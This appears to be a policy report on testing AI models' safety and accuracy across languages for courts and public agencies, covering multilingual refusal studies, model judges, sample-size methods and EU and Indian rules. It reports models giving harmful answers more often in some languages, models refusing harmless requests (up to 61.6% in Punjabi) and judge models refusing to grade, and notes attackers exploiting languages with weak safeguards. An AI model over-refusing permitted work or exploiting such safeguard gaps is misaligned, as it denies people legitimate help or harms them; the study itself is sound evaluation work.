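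On privacy, English did worse than the other languages. It was about 8% behind the best of them for one model and about 14% behind for the other. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, since one of the nine would probably beat English by luck. But the graders also noticed that English answers often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway, which is a likely reason for the difference. A benefits office holds a lot of personal data, so testing these models in English could have made them look worse on privacy than they were in the office's own language.

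The institutes ran the full test once per language and had few graders for most languages. They call the results indicative and treat the exercise mainly as practice for better tests.

### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that some models were least safe overall in English. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small or cheap versions, in ten languages ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 harmful prompts ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

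Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count each model once. By that count, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. All the configurations of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek's model were least safe in English, and so were two of Anthropic's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

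Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had understood too little Bengali to be harmful. They used a small OpenAI model to look for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in about 2% of Grok's responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. However, the check counted every refusal as understanding, so it would have missed refusals triggered by one alarming word in a request Grok didn't otherwise understand.

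The pattern may also depend on the prompts. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these now included eight of OpenAI's and eight fewer of Grok's than on the first set. It is therefore hard to say that a given company's models are reliably safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues don't know why the reversal happens, but they suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

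### Separating a hard prompt from a hard language

An unsafe answer in Bengali could mean that the model is unsafe in general, that the prompt is difficult in any language, that Bengali is difficult for every model, or that something goes wrong with this prompt in Bengali. A plain failure rate mixes all of these together. Zhang and colleagues separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Here the pupils are models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *l* is

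P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The terms are:

- θⱼ is model safety, meaning how safe the model is in general.
- δⱼₗ is how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) that model is in language *l* than in English.
- βᵢ is prompt difficulty, meaning how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English.
- γₗ is language difficulty, the extra difficulty that the language adds for every model and prompt.
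- τᵢₗ is the prompt-specific gap, the difficulty of this prompt in this language that the other terms don't explain.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose (with invented numbers) that α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If it is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and Swahili is slightly harder for all models (γ = 0.1), the probability falls to σ(1.4), or 80%. If a bad translation also adds a prompt-specific gap (τ = 1), the probability falls to 35%.

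Without a reference point, the method cannot separate a hard language from many prompts that each happen to be hard in it. The team therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave similarly in every language and assumed that their gaps were close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts were harder than in English and others easier. When half of all prompts were harder, it did worse than choosing the prompts at random. The estimates of γ and τ are therefore less certain than the count of 22 configurations, which also shows up in the raw failure rates.

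Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft. In languages with little data, a model was also more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on another. A test that sends each prompt only once, as the government institutes' test did, can miss this inconsistency.

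### When a model doesn't understand the request

Small models often fail to refuse harmful prompts in low-resource languages because they can't hold a conversation in those languages. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali to four small open models. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali prompts.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali prompts |
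|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

Llama gave substantive help with 12% of the Somali prompts. Counting every failure to refuse as dangerous would raise that figure to 93%, but most of the other non-refusals were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Across the four models, only nine answers were both compliant and in coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the best model at Somali. Aya complied with harmful requests less often in Somali than in English (4% compared with 17%).

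Three of these models are close to useless in Somali, so an agency would have little reason to use them for that language. But the agency might not realize how poor they are if nobody involved in choosing the model read Somali.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers grade answers from six older models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The graders recorded whether the model understood each prompt and whether its answer was harmful. Each pair of figures below gives the English result first, then the Yoruba.

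| Model | Refused | Gave a harmful answer | Understood the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |

Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful answers of any model tested in Yoruba, but this is weak evidence that it is safe because it understood only 8% of the prompts. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% and gave harmful answers to 28%.

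The table lists the models from worst to best at understanding Yoruba, and the share of harmful answers rises and then drops sharply. A model that understands almost no Yoruba gives few harmful answers because it can't follow the requests. One that understands more can help with a harmful request without detecting that it is harmful, and one that understands nearly everything can refuse. Six models are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in other ways. But if it is real, a government that pays to improve a weak model's Yoruba could make the model more dangerous before making it safer.

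The comprehension figures are rough. GPT-4o mini scored higher on comprehension in Yoruba than in English, perhaps because graders didn't always count a short refusal as evidence of understanding. Llama 3.1 8B apparently gave harmful answers to more prompts than it understood. Each figure is based on about 120 answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, another Nigerian language. This evidence is weak because Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so one prompt changes the rate by seven points, and framed the English prompts differently. The software also detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. When Anyanwu and colleagues tested an older model,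 Gemini 2.0 Flash, it also refused 55% of Yoruba prompts, but native speakers judged only 6% of its answers harmful.

### Do newer models close the gap?

The best recent model tested in African languages is almost as safe in them as in English. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, tested ten models in October 2026 on prompts in Yoruba, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and six other African languages, and on English versions of the same prompts. Half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, so a model could lose points for refusing too much. Here are seven of the ten, with scores out of 100:

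| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about two points and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 44. A model's size and language ability seem to matter more than its age. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are both 2026 releases, but their small versions still lost 36 and 42 points. Across all ten models, the safety ranking in African languages nearly matches the ranking for language quality (a rank correlation of 0.93).

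One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave all these scores. It belongs to the same family as the winner and may favour answers like its own. It may also have given some answers lower safety scores because their language was poor. But Azime and colleagues saw the same problem when they examined the answers. Many models failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were broken or incomplete. A simple count of refusals could record those failures as good behaviour.

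Agencies could add a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the main model. Most of the filters that Azime and colleagues tested would be a poor choice in African languages. Nearly half scored 53.1 or less out of 100 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, when guessing would score about 50. Meta's Llama Guard tended to let harmful prompts through, while most of the others blocked too many harmless ones. The researchers also trained a small filter on similar prompts, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. This suggests that some of the poor performance comes from a lack of suitable training data, which a government could pay for.

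### How reliable are model judges?

Reading thousands of answers in ten languages takes many people, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others, which can make a model's safety appear to differ between languages when it doesn't, or hide a real difference. In the government institutes' test, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, it disagreed with them on 5% or less.

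The judge's most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, it accepted 40 that humans had found unacceptable and rejected none that humans had accepted. Relying on the judge would have raised the model's score by ten percentage points, about as much as the usual gap between English and other languages. The institutes avoided this by basing their published safety rates on human grades. In Swahili, the judge made both kinds of mistake. It once failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't".

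Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Japanese team notes that graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which probably made them agree with it more often.

Zhang and colleagues report that their judge, GPT-5.2, gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict as human graders 93–97% of the time. But native speakers graded the sample only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and graders used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the humans averaged about 0.75 in the three languages with native speakers and 0.91 in the others. With only 30 answers per language, the gap may be due to chance, or translation may have hidden the details that people and judges disagree about.

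Bad grading seems unlikely to explain why Grok looked less safe in English than in Bengali. If Grok had given harmful answers 22% of the time in both languages, the judge would have had to miss about 44% of the harmful Bengali answers to produce the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The team also checked 300 prompts and answers by hand from the models that did worst in English, which makes such a large error less likely.

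Grading errors may matter more in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested ten models on the same 500 prompts in twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All twelve versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time, which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take as proof that safety doesn't carry over between languages.

That figure would be low even if the models behaved identically in every language, because the judge makes errors. Its agreement with human graders was 0.64 on the same 0 to 1 scale, which means they gave the same label roughly 76% of the time. If the judge had an independent 76% chance of labelling each version correctly, all twelve labels would match only about 4% of the time (0.76¹²). Real errors aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but the judge could still account for a large part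 of the inconsistency. On a looser measure, the models were between 58% and 85% consistent across languages.

The differences between models in *IndicSafe* are too large for grading errors to explain. The judge labelled about 1% of Grok-3's answers unsafe, 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's, 21% of GPT-4o mini's and 50% of Qwen 1.5's. An agency working in Telugu would have avoided far more unsafe answers by choosing a safer model than by using the same model in Hindi.

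AI models used as judges can also refuse to grade answers. The version of Claude that graded Dahir's Somali test refused to label 34 of 800 answers, so Dahir labelled them by hand. Azime and colleagues had similar trouble with some of the models they tried as judges.

### Translation and the choice of prompts

A bad translation can make a safe model look unsafe. In Zhang and colleagues' Bengali prompts, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up. The judge marked more than half of the models' answers to it as unsafe, although many were presumably harmless answers to an odd question. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. Bad translations caused some of the most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps, so it can't account for the general pattern.

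An accurate translation of a safety test may still test something different from the original. In the government institutes' test, the Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One of the copyright questions no longer described a violation, because the poem in it was out of copyright under that law.

Even in English, a model's refusal rate can differ widely between tests. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of Dahir's English prompts but only 21% of those used by Anyanwu and colleagues. Dahir took the prompts from two well-known public tests, which the model's developers may have used in training, and also instructed the model to be harmless. Anyanwu and colleagues did not give that instruction, and more than half of their prompts were new ones about Nigeria. A developer's high refusal rate on a public English test may therefore not hold for new English prompts, let alone Somali ones.

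### Refusing harmless requests

Police and courts have good reasons to ask about violence, drugs and abuse, so a model that refuses too much could be as big a problem for them as one that refuses too little. Over-refusal also varies by language. In *IndicSafe*, the small Mistral model refused up to 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. On Dahir's Somali prompts, Aya 23 refused 34% of the harmless ones but only 5% of the harmful ones.

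Aya's refusals in Somali therefore had little to do with whether a request was harmful. If a government used it to run a complaints line, it could refuse to help someone reporting a stolen phone and give a nonsensical answer to someone asking how to steal one. The person reporting the theft would probably be worse off, because they might take the refusal as the government's answer.

### Does a model express the same values in every language?

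A model can pass every refusal test and still treat people differently depending on their language. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users asked three Claude models for something subjective, such as advice. The conversations were in the 20 languages people use most with those models. Claude labelled which of 339 values appeared in the answers, and the researchers condensed these labels into four scales, including warmth versus rigour.

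Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic adjusted these comparisons for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Its example is two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. An official who asked Claude in Hindi to criticise a draft decision might likewise get less criticism than a colleague who asked in English.

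The study's four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study. That model could have labeled a language's ordinary politeness as warmth. Anthropic tested for such bias with 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule it out. The study's conversations all came from two weeks in May 2026, and its 20 languages probably don't include Yoruba or Somali.

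Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many are desirable. Some may reflect what people expect from a conversation in their language. The study didn't measure refusals, so it can't show that Claude's greater deference in Arabic makes it less safe.

### What an English result can predict

A model's general safety and a prompt's general difficulty largely carry over between languages. Zhang and colleagues tested this by leaving out all the data for one language and predicting its results from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe response in the missing language, their method rated the safe one as more likely to be safe about 87.5% of the time. But the method used data from nine languages, and an agency with only English results would have much less data to predict from.

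English scores also help identify the best models. In *AFRIGUARD*, the three models that scored highest for safety in English were also the top three in the African languages, in the same order. Among the other seven, the English ranking did not predict the African-language ranking (rank correlation of −0.14). Gemma 4 E4B was the best of the seven in English but only fifth among them in the African languages. Those seven are small open models, which an agency might choose because of cost or confidentiality rules. Agencies that do so can learn the least from an English test, so they are the most likely to need a safety result in their own language.

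A safety result in English doesn't predict how large the gap with another language will be, or even whether English will be the safer language. *AFRIGUARD* gives some reason to expect the strongest models to be nearly as safe in Yoruba as in English, although its headline scores are averages across ten languages. The Telugu results cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the Somali results cover four small models that could barely write the language. None of these studies shows how safe a leading model of late 2026 is in Telugu or Somali.

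## What should an agency test before deployment, and what do the rules require?

An agency should find out how often a tool makes serious mistakes on the agency's own work, in every language the tool will handle. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor India's draft court rules clearly require this. The AI Act may implicitly require such testing for some systems from December 2027, but it probably exempts many tools that only transcribe or translate. India's draft makes testing optional. A rough first test would take a few days of grading, but a thorough one would need over a thousand cases per language.

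### What refusal tests leave out

A model could refuse every harmful request in Telugu and still transcribe a court recording wrongly. If a witness says "I did not see him take it" and the tool drops the "not", the transcript falsely records the witness as having seen it happen. Testing refusals wouldn't catch this error, because a clerk who asks for a transcript isn't making a harmful request.

Omissions are harder to spot than wrong words. A benefits letter in Somali may read well without the sentence about the right to appeal, and only someone who compares it with the original will notice. Slant is even harder to spot. A summary that changes "he couldn't give the date" to "he wouldn't give the date" makes an asylum seeker look evasive, even though it correctly records that he gave no date.

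Chatbots can also answer from the wrong document. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a joint article by South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme, cites research finding that models tend to use sources in the language of the question over others, even if there are only a few. A chatbot asked a question in Somali might therefore rely on an old Somali leaflet when the current rules exist only in English. A good test would include such cases. Refusal tests are still worth running on a public chatbot, because anyone can ask it for anything.

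### A test an agency could run

A court that wants to use AI to transcribe Telugu testimony should start by testing the software on recordings of its own hearings, including those with a bad microphone, two people talking at once, or a witness who switches into English mid-sentence.

If the tool answers questions or writes letters, Telugu speakers should write the test material. Translated tests can sound unnatural, drift from the original meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. The brief concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but translation causes the same problems in a benefits test. An English question about a mother-in-law wouldn't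 test whether a chatbot can handle *atta*, a Telugu word that can mean either mother-in-law or aunt.

The court should define a serious error before anyone sees the results, for instance as one that could change a judge's decision. Dropping a "not" or swapping the victim and attacker would count, but a missing comma wouldn't. Two native speakers who know court work should then grade each passage without knowing whether software or a stenographer produced it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining native fluency with subject expertise, since a fluent grader with no legal training could miss a wrong legal term.

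The court should report results separately for each language and dialect, along with how often the graders disagreed. If a tool makes serious errors in 2% of passages for nine tenths of witnesses and in 12% for the remaining tenth, who speak a different dialect, its average error rate is 3%. That average looks acceptable even though the tool may be unusable in the second dialect.

The court also needs to know how often its current records contain serious errors. A tool that makes serious errors in 4% of passages would improve on handwritten notes with serious errors in 6%, but not on a stenographer's record with serious errors in 1%.

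The court should test the finished product in the setup it will use, with its own microphones and any added vocabulary or filters. If the product does badly, a separate test of the underlying model can help show why. The court should keep the test recordings private, so the vendor can't train on them, and repeat the test after major updates.

### How many cases?

To detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, an agency needs about 1,140 graded cases on each side of the comparison. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases per side is roughly

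*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

The number of test cases depends on what the agency compares. If it compares each language with a single set of English cases, it needs 1,140 cases per language and another 1,140 in English. For the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, that is about 25,000 cases, plus the English ones. If it compares the tool with human work in each language, it needs about twice as many. Judging each dialect separately would take 1,140 cases per dialect.

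Small differences are expensive to detect, and large ones are cheap:

| Serious errors on one side | Serious errors on the other | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 6% | about 370 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |

These figures assume the cases are unrelated. Passages from one hearing share a speaker and a microphone, so errors in them tend to occur together. To allow for this, the agency should multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of passages per hearing and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten passages per hearing and a ρ of 0.1, it would need 1.9 times as many cases, or about 2,170. The agency therefore learns more by testing a few passages from each of many hearings than by testing long extracts from a few.

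### Cheaper tests

Many tools for low-resource languages are bad enough for a small test to expose them. An agency could grade 100 cases and reject the tool if seven or more contain a serious error. A tool that makes serious errors in 2% of cases would fail this test about four times in a thousand, while one that makes them in 15% of cases would nearly always fail. But a tool with a 4% rate would pass about nine times in ten, so this test isn't enough for asylum interviews or criminal trials.

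Graders can also focus on passages where mistakes do the most damage, such as those with names, dates and negatives. Errors are likely to be more common there, and about 200 cases on each side are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. But the result would overstate how often the tool fails on ordinary testimony.

The court can also use fewer recordings if it gives the stenographer and the software the same ones, so that a noisy recording makes the test harder for both. If half of the stenographer's serious errors are in passages that the software also gets wrong, the court needs about 780 shared recordings instead of 1,140 for each.

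A model judge could read thousands of letters cheaply, but it makes too many mistakes to measure a 2% error rate by itself. If it wrongly flags 5% of good letters and 2% of all letters are bad, at least seven in ten of the letters it flags will be good. People could still use it to decide which letters to read first, as long as they also check a random sample of the letters it passes. The Frontier Model Forum advises checking model judges separately in each language, which makes sense because their grades differed from human graders' much more often in Japanese and Telugu than in some other languages.

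### Who could pay?

For a country like India, the cost is modest. If two graders each spend ten minutes on a case, 1,140 cases take 380 hours and 25,000 take about 8,400 hours, roughly a year's work for five people. At 1,000 rupees an hour, which is a guess, grading the 25,000 cases would cost 8.4 million rupees. That is less than 2% of what India's e-courts project has set aside for AI and other new technology. Collecting the recordings would cost extra, and comparing the tool with human work would roughly double the cost.

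A single district court or a small country's benefits office couldn't do this for every language, but courts that share a language could share a test. The High Courts serving Hindi-speaking areas, for example, need only one good Hindi test between them, with extra cases for local dialects. Vendors could pay too, as long as someone else chooses the recordings and the graders.

No vendor has much reason to pay for testing in a language with few speakers, so governments or donors would have to. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes are well placed to bring together experts who are native speakers. India's draft court rules would create a research centre to evaluate AI tools and keep a central record of the evaluations for courts and public institutions. That centre seems the obvious body to run the 22-language test.

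### What developers test now

Developers' published results can't replace an agency's own test, because they cover few languages and mostly measure something other than the agency's task. The exam scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5 and Anthropic published for its Claude models cover only 13 or 14 languages besides English, and Anthropic's leave out Telugu and Somali. A good exam score makes a model worth trying, but it doesn't show how many benefits letters it would get wrong.

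Safety tests cover even fewer languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. AILuminate, one of the broader safety tests, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve kinds of harm but only in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. Companies may test in more languages than they report, but an agency can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

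The Frontier Model Forum proposes testing languages in tiers because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth. High-priority languages would get full coverage. Developers would choose these by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. Other languages would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and targeted research. Jailbreak tests would have to cover more languages, since an attacker can use any language in which a model's safeguards are weak.

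This approach suits companies worried about weapons better than it suits courts, because a developer can reasonably start with the languages attackers are most likely to use, but a court can't choose who appears before it. Prioritising languages partly by available resources would also favour those that already have good tools. A court could adapt the approach by running full tests in the languages it hears every week and quick screens in others, and using no AI in languages it hasn't tested.

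### Which African languages are ready for safety tests?

Even developers willing to test in many languages may lack the material to do so. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) sorted African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in safety benchmarks, based on the amount of text available, how well models performed, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy.

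| Category | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Yoruba, Somali, Hausa, Swahili, Amharic |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Bemba |
| Emerging | 33 | Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kamba, Wolof |
| Foundational support needed | All the rest | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Fully ready" means that researchers could build a decent safety test in the language, not that AI is safe to use in it. Somali is in the top group, yet the small open models that Dahir tested could barely hold a conversation in Somali.

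The ranking is rough because Azime and colleagues relied on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and because whether a country has a national AI policy depends more on its government than on its languages. They counted only 12 African countries with such a policy. Kenya was still drafting its own, which may have lowered the rankings of Kikuyu, Kamba and Dholuo. Good safety tests may be years away for several languages that witnesses speak in Kenya's courts.

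Song and colleagues also say that AI still can't be systematically tested for safety in most of the world's low-resource languages. They want developers to set measurable thresholds for claiming to support a language, which would help buyers.

A court could still test transcripts in Dholuo without a public benchmark. It would need recordings and a few people who know the language and the law.

### The EU's AI Act

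The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as including AI for policing, migration, the administration of justice and essential services. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

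Article 10 doesn't mention language. Still, a company selling a system to assess Pashto speakers' asylum claims could hardly call its test data representative if none of it was in Pashto. The Act therefore probably requires some testing of high-risk systems in the languages they will be used in. But it sets no minimum number of test cases or maximum error rate in Article 10, and the article doesn't require graders to be native speakers. A company might also avoid the requirement by describing its product as a tool for German only.

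The larger gap is in which systems count as high-risk. In examples for asylum and border authorities, the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* exempts tools that only transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or write neutral summaries, because the Commission treats these as preparatory tasks. Chatbots that answer applicants' common questions are outside the high-risk category altogether. So the duty to use representative data would mostly not apply to the systems whose output depends most on language. The same reasoning would probably exempt a tool that only transcribes court hearings.

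A tool loses the exemption if it goes beyond these tasks, for instance by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements", as a bad translation does. A lawyer could argue that a tool that often invents content isn't merely preparing the file, but the exemption depends on what the maker intends the tool to do, which doesn't include mistranslating.

Several exempt tools could also cause serious harm together. For example, one might transcribe two interviews, another translate them, and a third highlight word-for-word differences. The European Commission also treats the third tool as exempt if it doesn't judge credibility. Officials could then mistake translation errors for contradictions. The Commission treats some combinations of harmless parts as high-risk, but its example concerns scoring travellers, and it isn't clear that the principle would cover this case.

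Some language-dependent systems are clearly in the high-risk group. The European Commission includes software that infers an asylum seeker's origin from recorded speech, as Germany's dialect test does. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* also includes police tools that analyse victims' statements to assess the risk of domestic violence. If such a tool misinterprets a statement in Arabic, it could rate a woman in danger as safe.

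These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A future standard on data could spell out how to test by language.

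The Commission could also narrow the exemption. Its guidelines on what counts as high-risk are still a draft from May 2026 with no timetable for adoption, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

### India's draft court rules

India's draft relies more on people checking each document than on testing the tool beforehand. Under the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), an official would have to review every AI transcript and certify its accuracy. A person would also have to check that translations are faithful to the original. These duties would apply in every language and cover the same tools that the EU's examples exempt.

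But checking each transcript doesn't show whether the tool is worse in Malayalam than in Hindi, or whether tired officials are missing errors. Under the draft, a court would need an assessment of a tool's training data and its risks of bias and error before approving it. Under a separate clause, the approving body "may" order testing in a controlled environment "in suitable cases". The draft prohibits tools that introduce or worsen bias based on language, but it doesn't require a court to measure accuracy in each language, which is how the court would find such bias.

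Another loophole lets an officer skip verification of AI output by recording the reasons in writing, though it isn't clear how that fits with the mandatory checks on transcripts. Chief justices could also relax many of the rules for particular courts or systems. Courts would have to audit their tools in-house every year, without giving outsiders the source code or datasets. An independent test may still be possible, since outsiders can compare recordings with transcripts without seeing any code.

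Courts could use the mandatory checks to test the tool cheaply. If officials saved every correction along with the witness's language and dialect, a busy court would have thousands of checked passages within months. Someone would need to recheck a random sample to estimate how many errors the officials had missed. The approving body could then permit the tool only for languages in which it does well, because the draft already lets the body attach conditions.

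None of this is in force. The Supreme Court of India extended the deadline for comments to 15 July 2026, and Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. After adoption, each High Court's chief justice would choose when the rules start there, and courts would then have a year to review tools already in use. Kerala's trial courts, for example, have had to use AI transcription since November 2025.

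### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 come closest to addressing language directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their signatories recognise the need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. But the commitments are voluntary and general, so they don't oblige anyone to test a particular tool in Telugu, for example, before a court uses it.

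| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Is testing in the language of use compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Probably, for high-risk systems, though not by name. Many transcription and translation tools are likely to be exempt |
| India's draft court rules | Draft | No. Testing is optional, but people must check transcripts and translations |
| New Delhi commitments | Voluntary | No |

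### Would a duty to test delay useful tools?

A strict duty to test could do the most harm to people with the fewest resources. A judge in Patna who writes testimony by hand needs a transcription tool now, and each month of testing adds another month of illegible records. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments gave more time without fixing this. India's draft rules similarly include a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and they require a court that refuses to allow a tool to give written reasons.

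The objection is especially serious for small languages. A full test needs as many test cases for Kikuyu, with eight million speakers, as for Hindi, with hundreds of millions, so vendors might respond to a costly testing requirement by dropping Kikuyu. And if most low-resource languages can't yet be systematically tested for safety, a rule requiring a formal safety benchmark would in effect ban AI in those languages.

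The objection is a good argument against requiring the full test everywhere, but it only weakly supports dropping tests altogether. Grading 100 cases takes two people about two days each. That is a short delay for a tool that a court may use for years, and the grading would catch the worst products. An agency could use a passing tool for low-stakes work, such as answering questions about appointments, while testing it further for asylum interviews. Comparing the tool with current practice also helps the people the objection is about, because a court that finds the tool better than its present records has good reason to adopt it quickly.

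People with the fewest resources are also the least able to protect themselves from a bad tool, because they often can't check a translation or hire someone who can. In some languages, an agency may struggle to find even two qualified people to grade 100 letters. If it can't, it has a good reason not to send letters in that language, because it would have nobody to notice errors.
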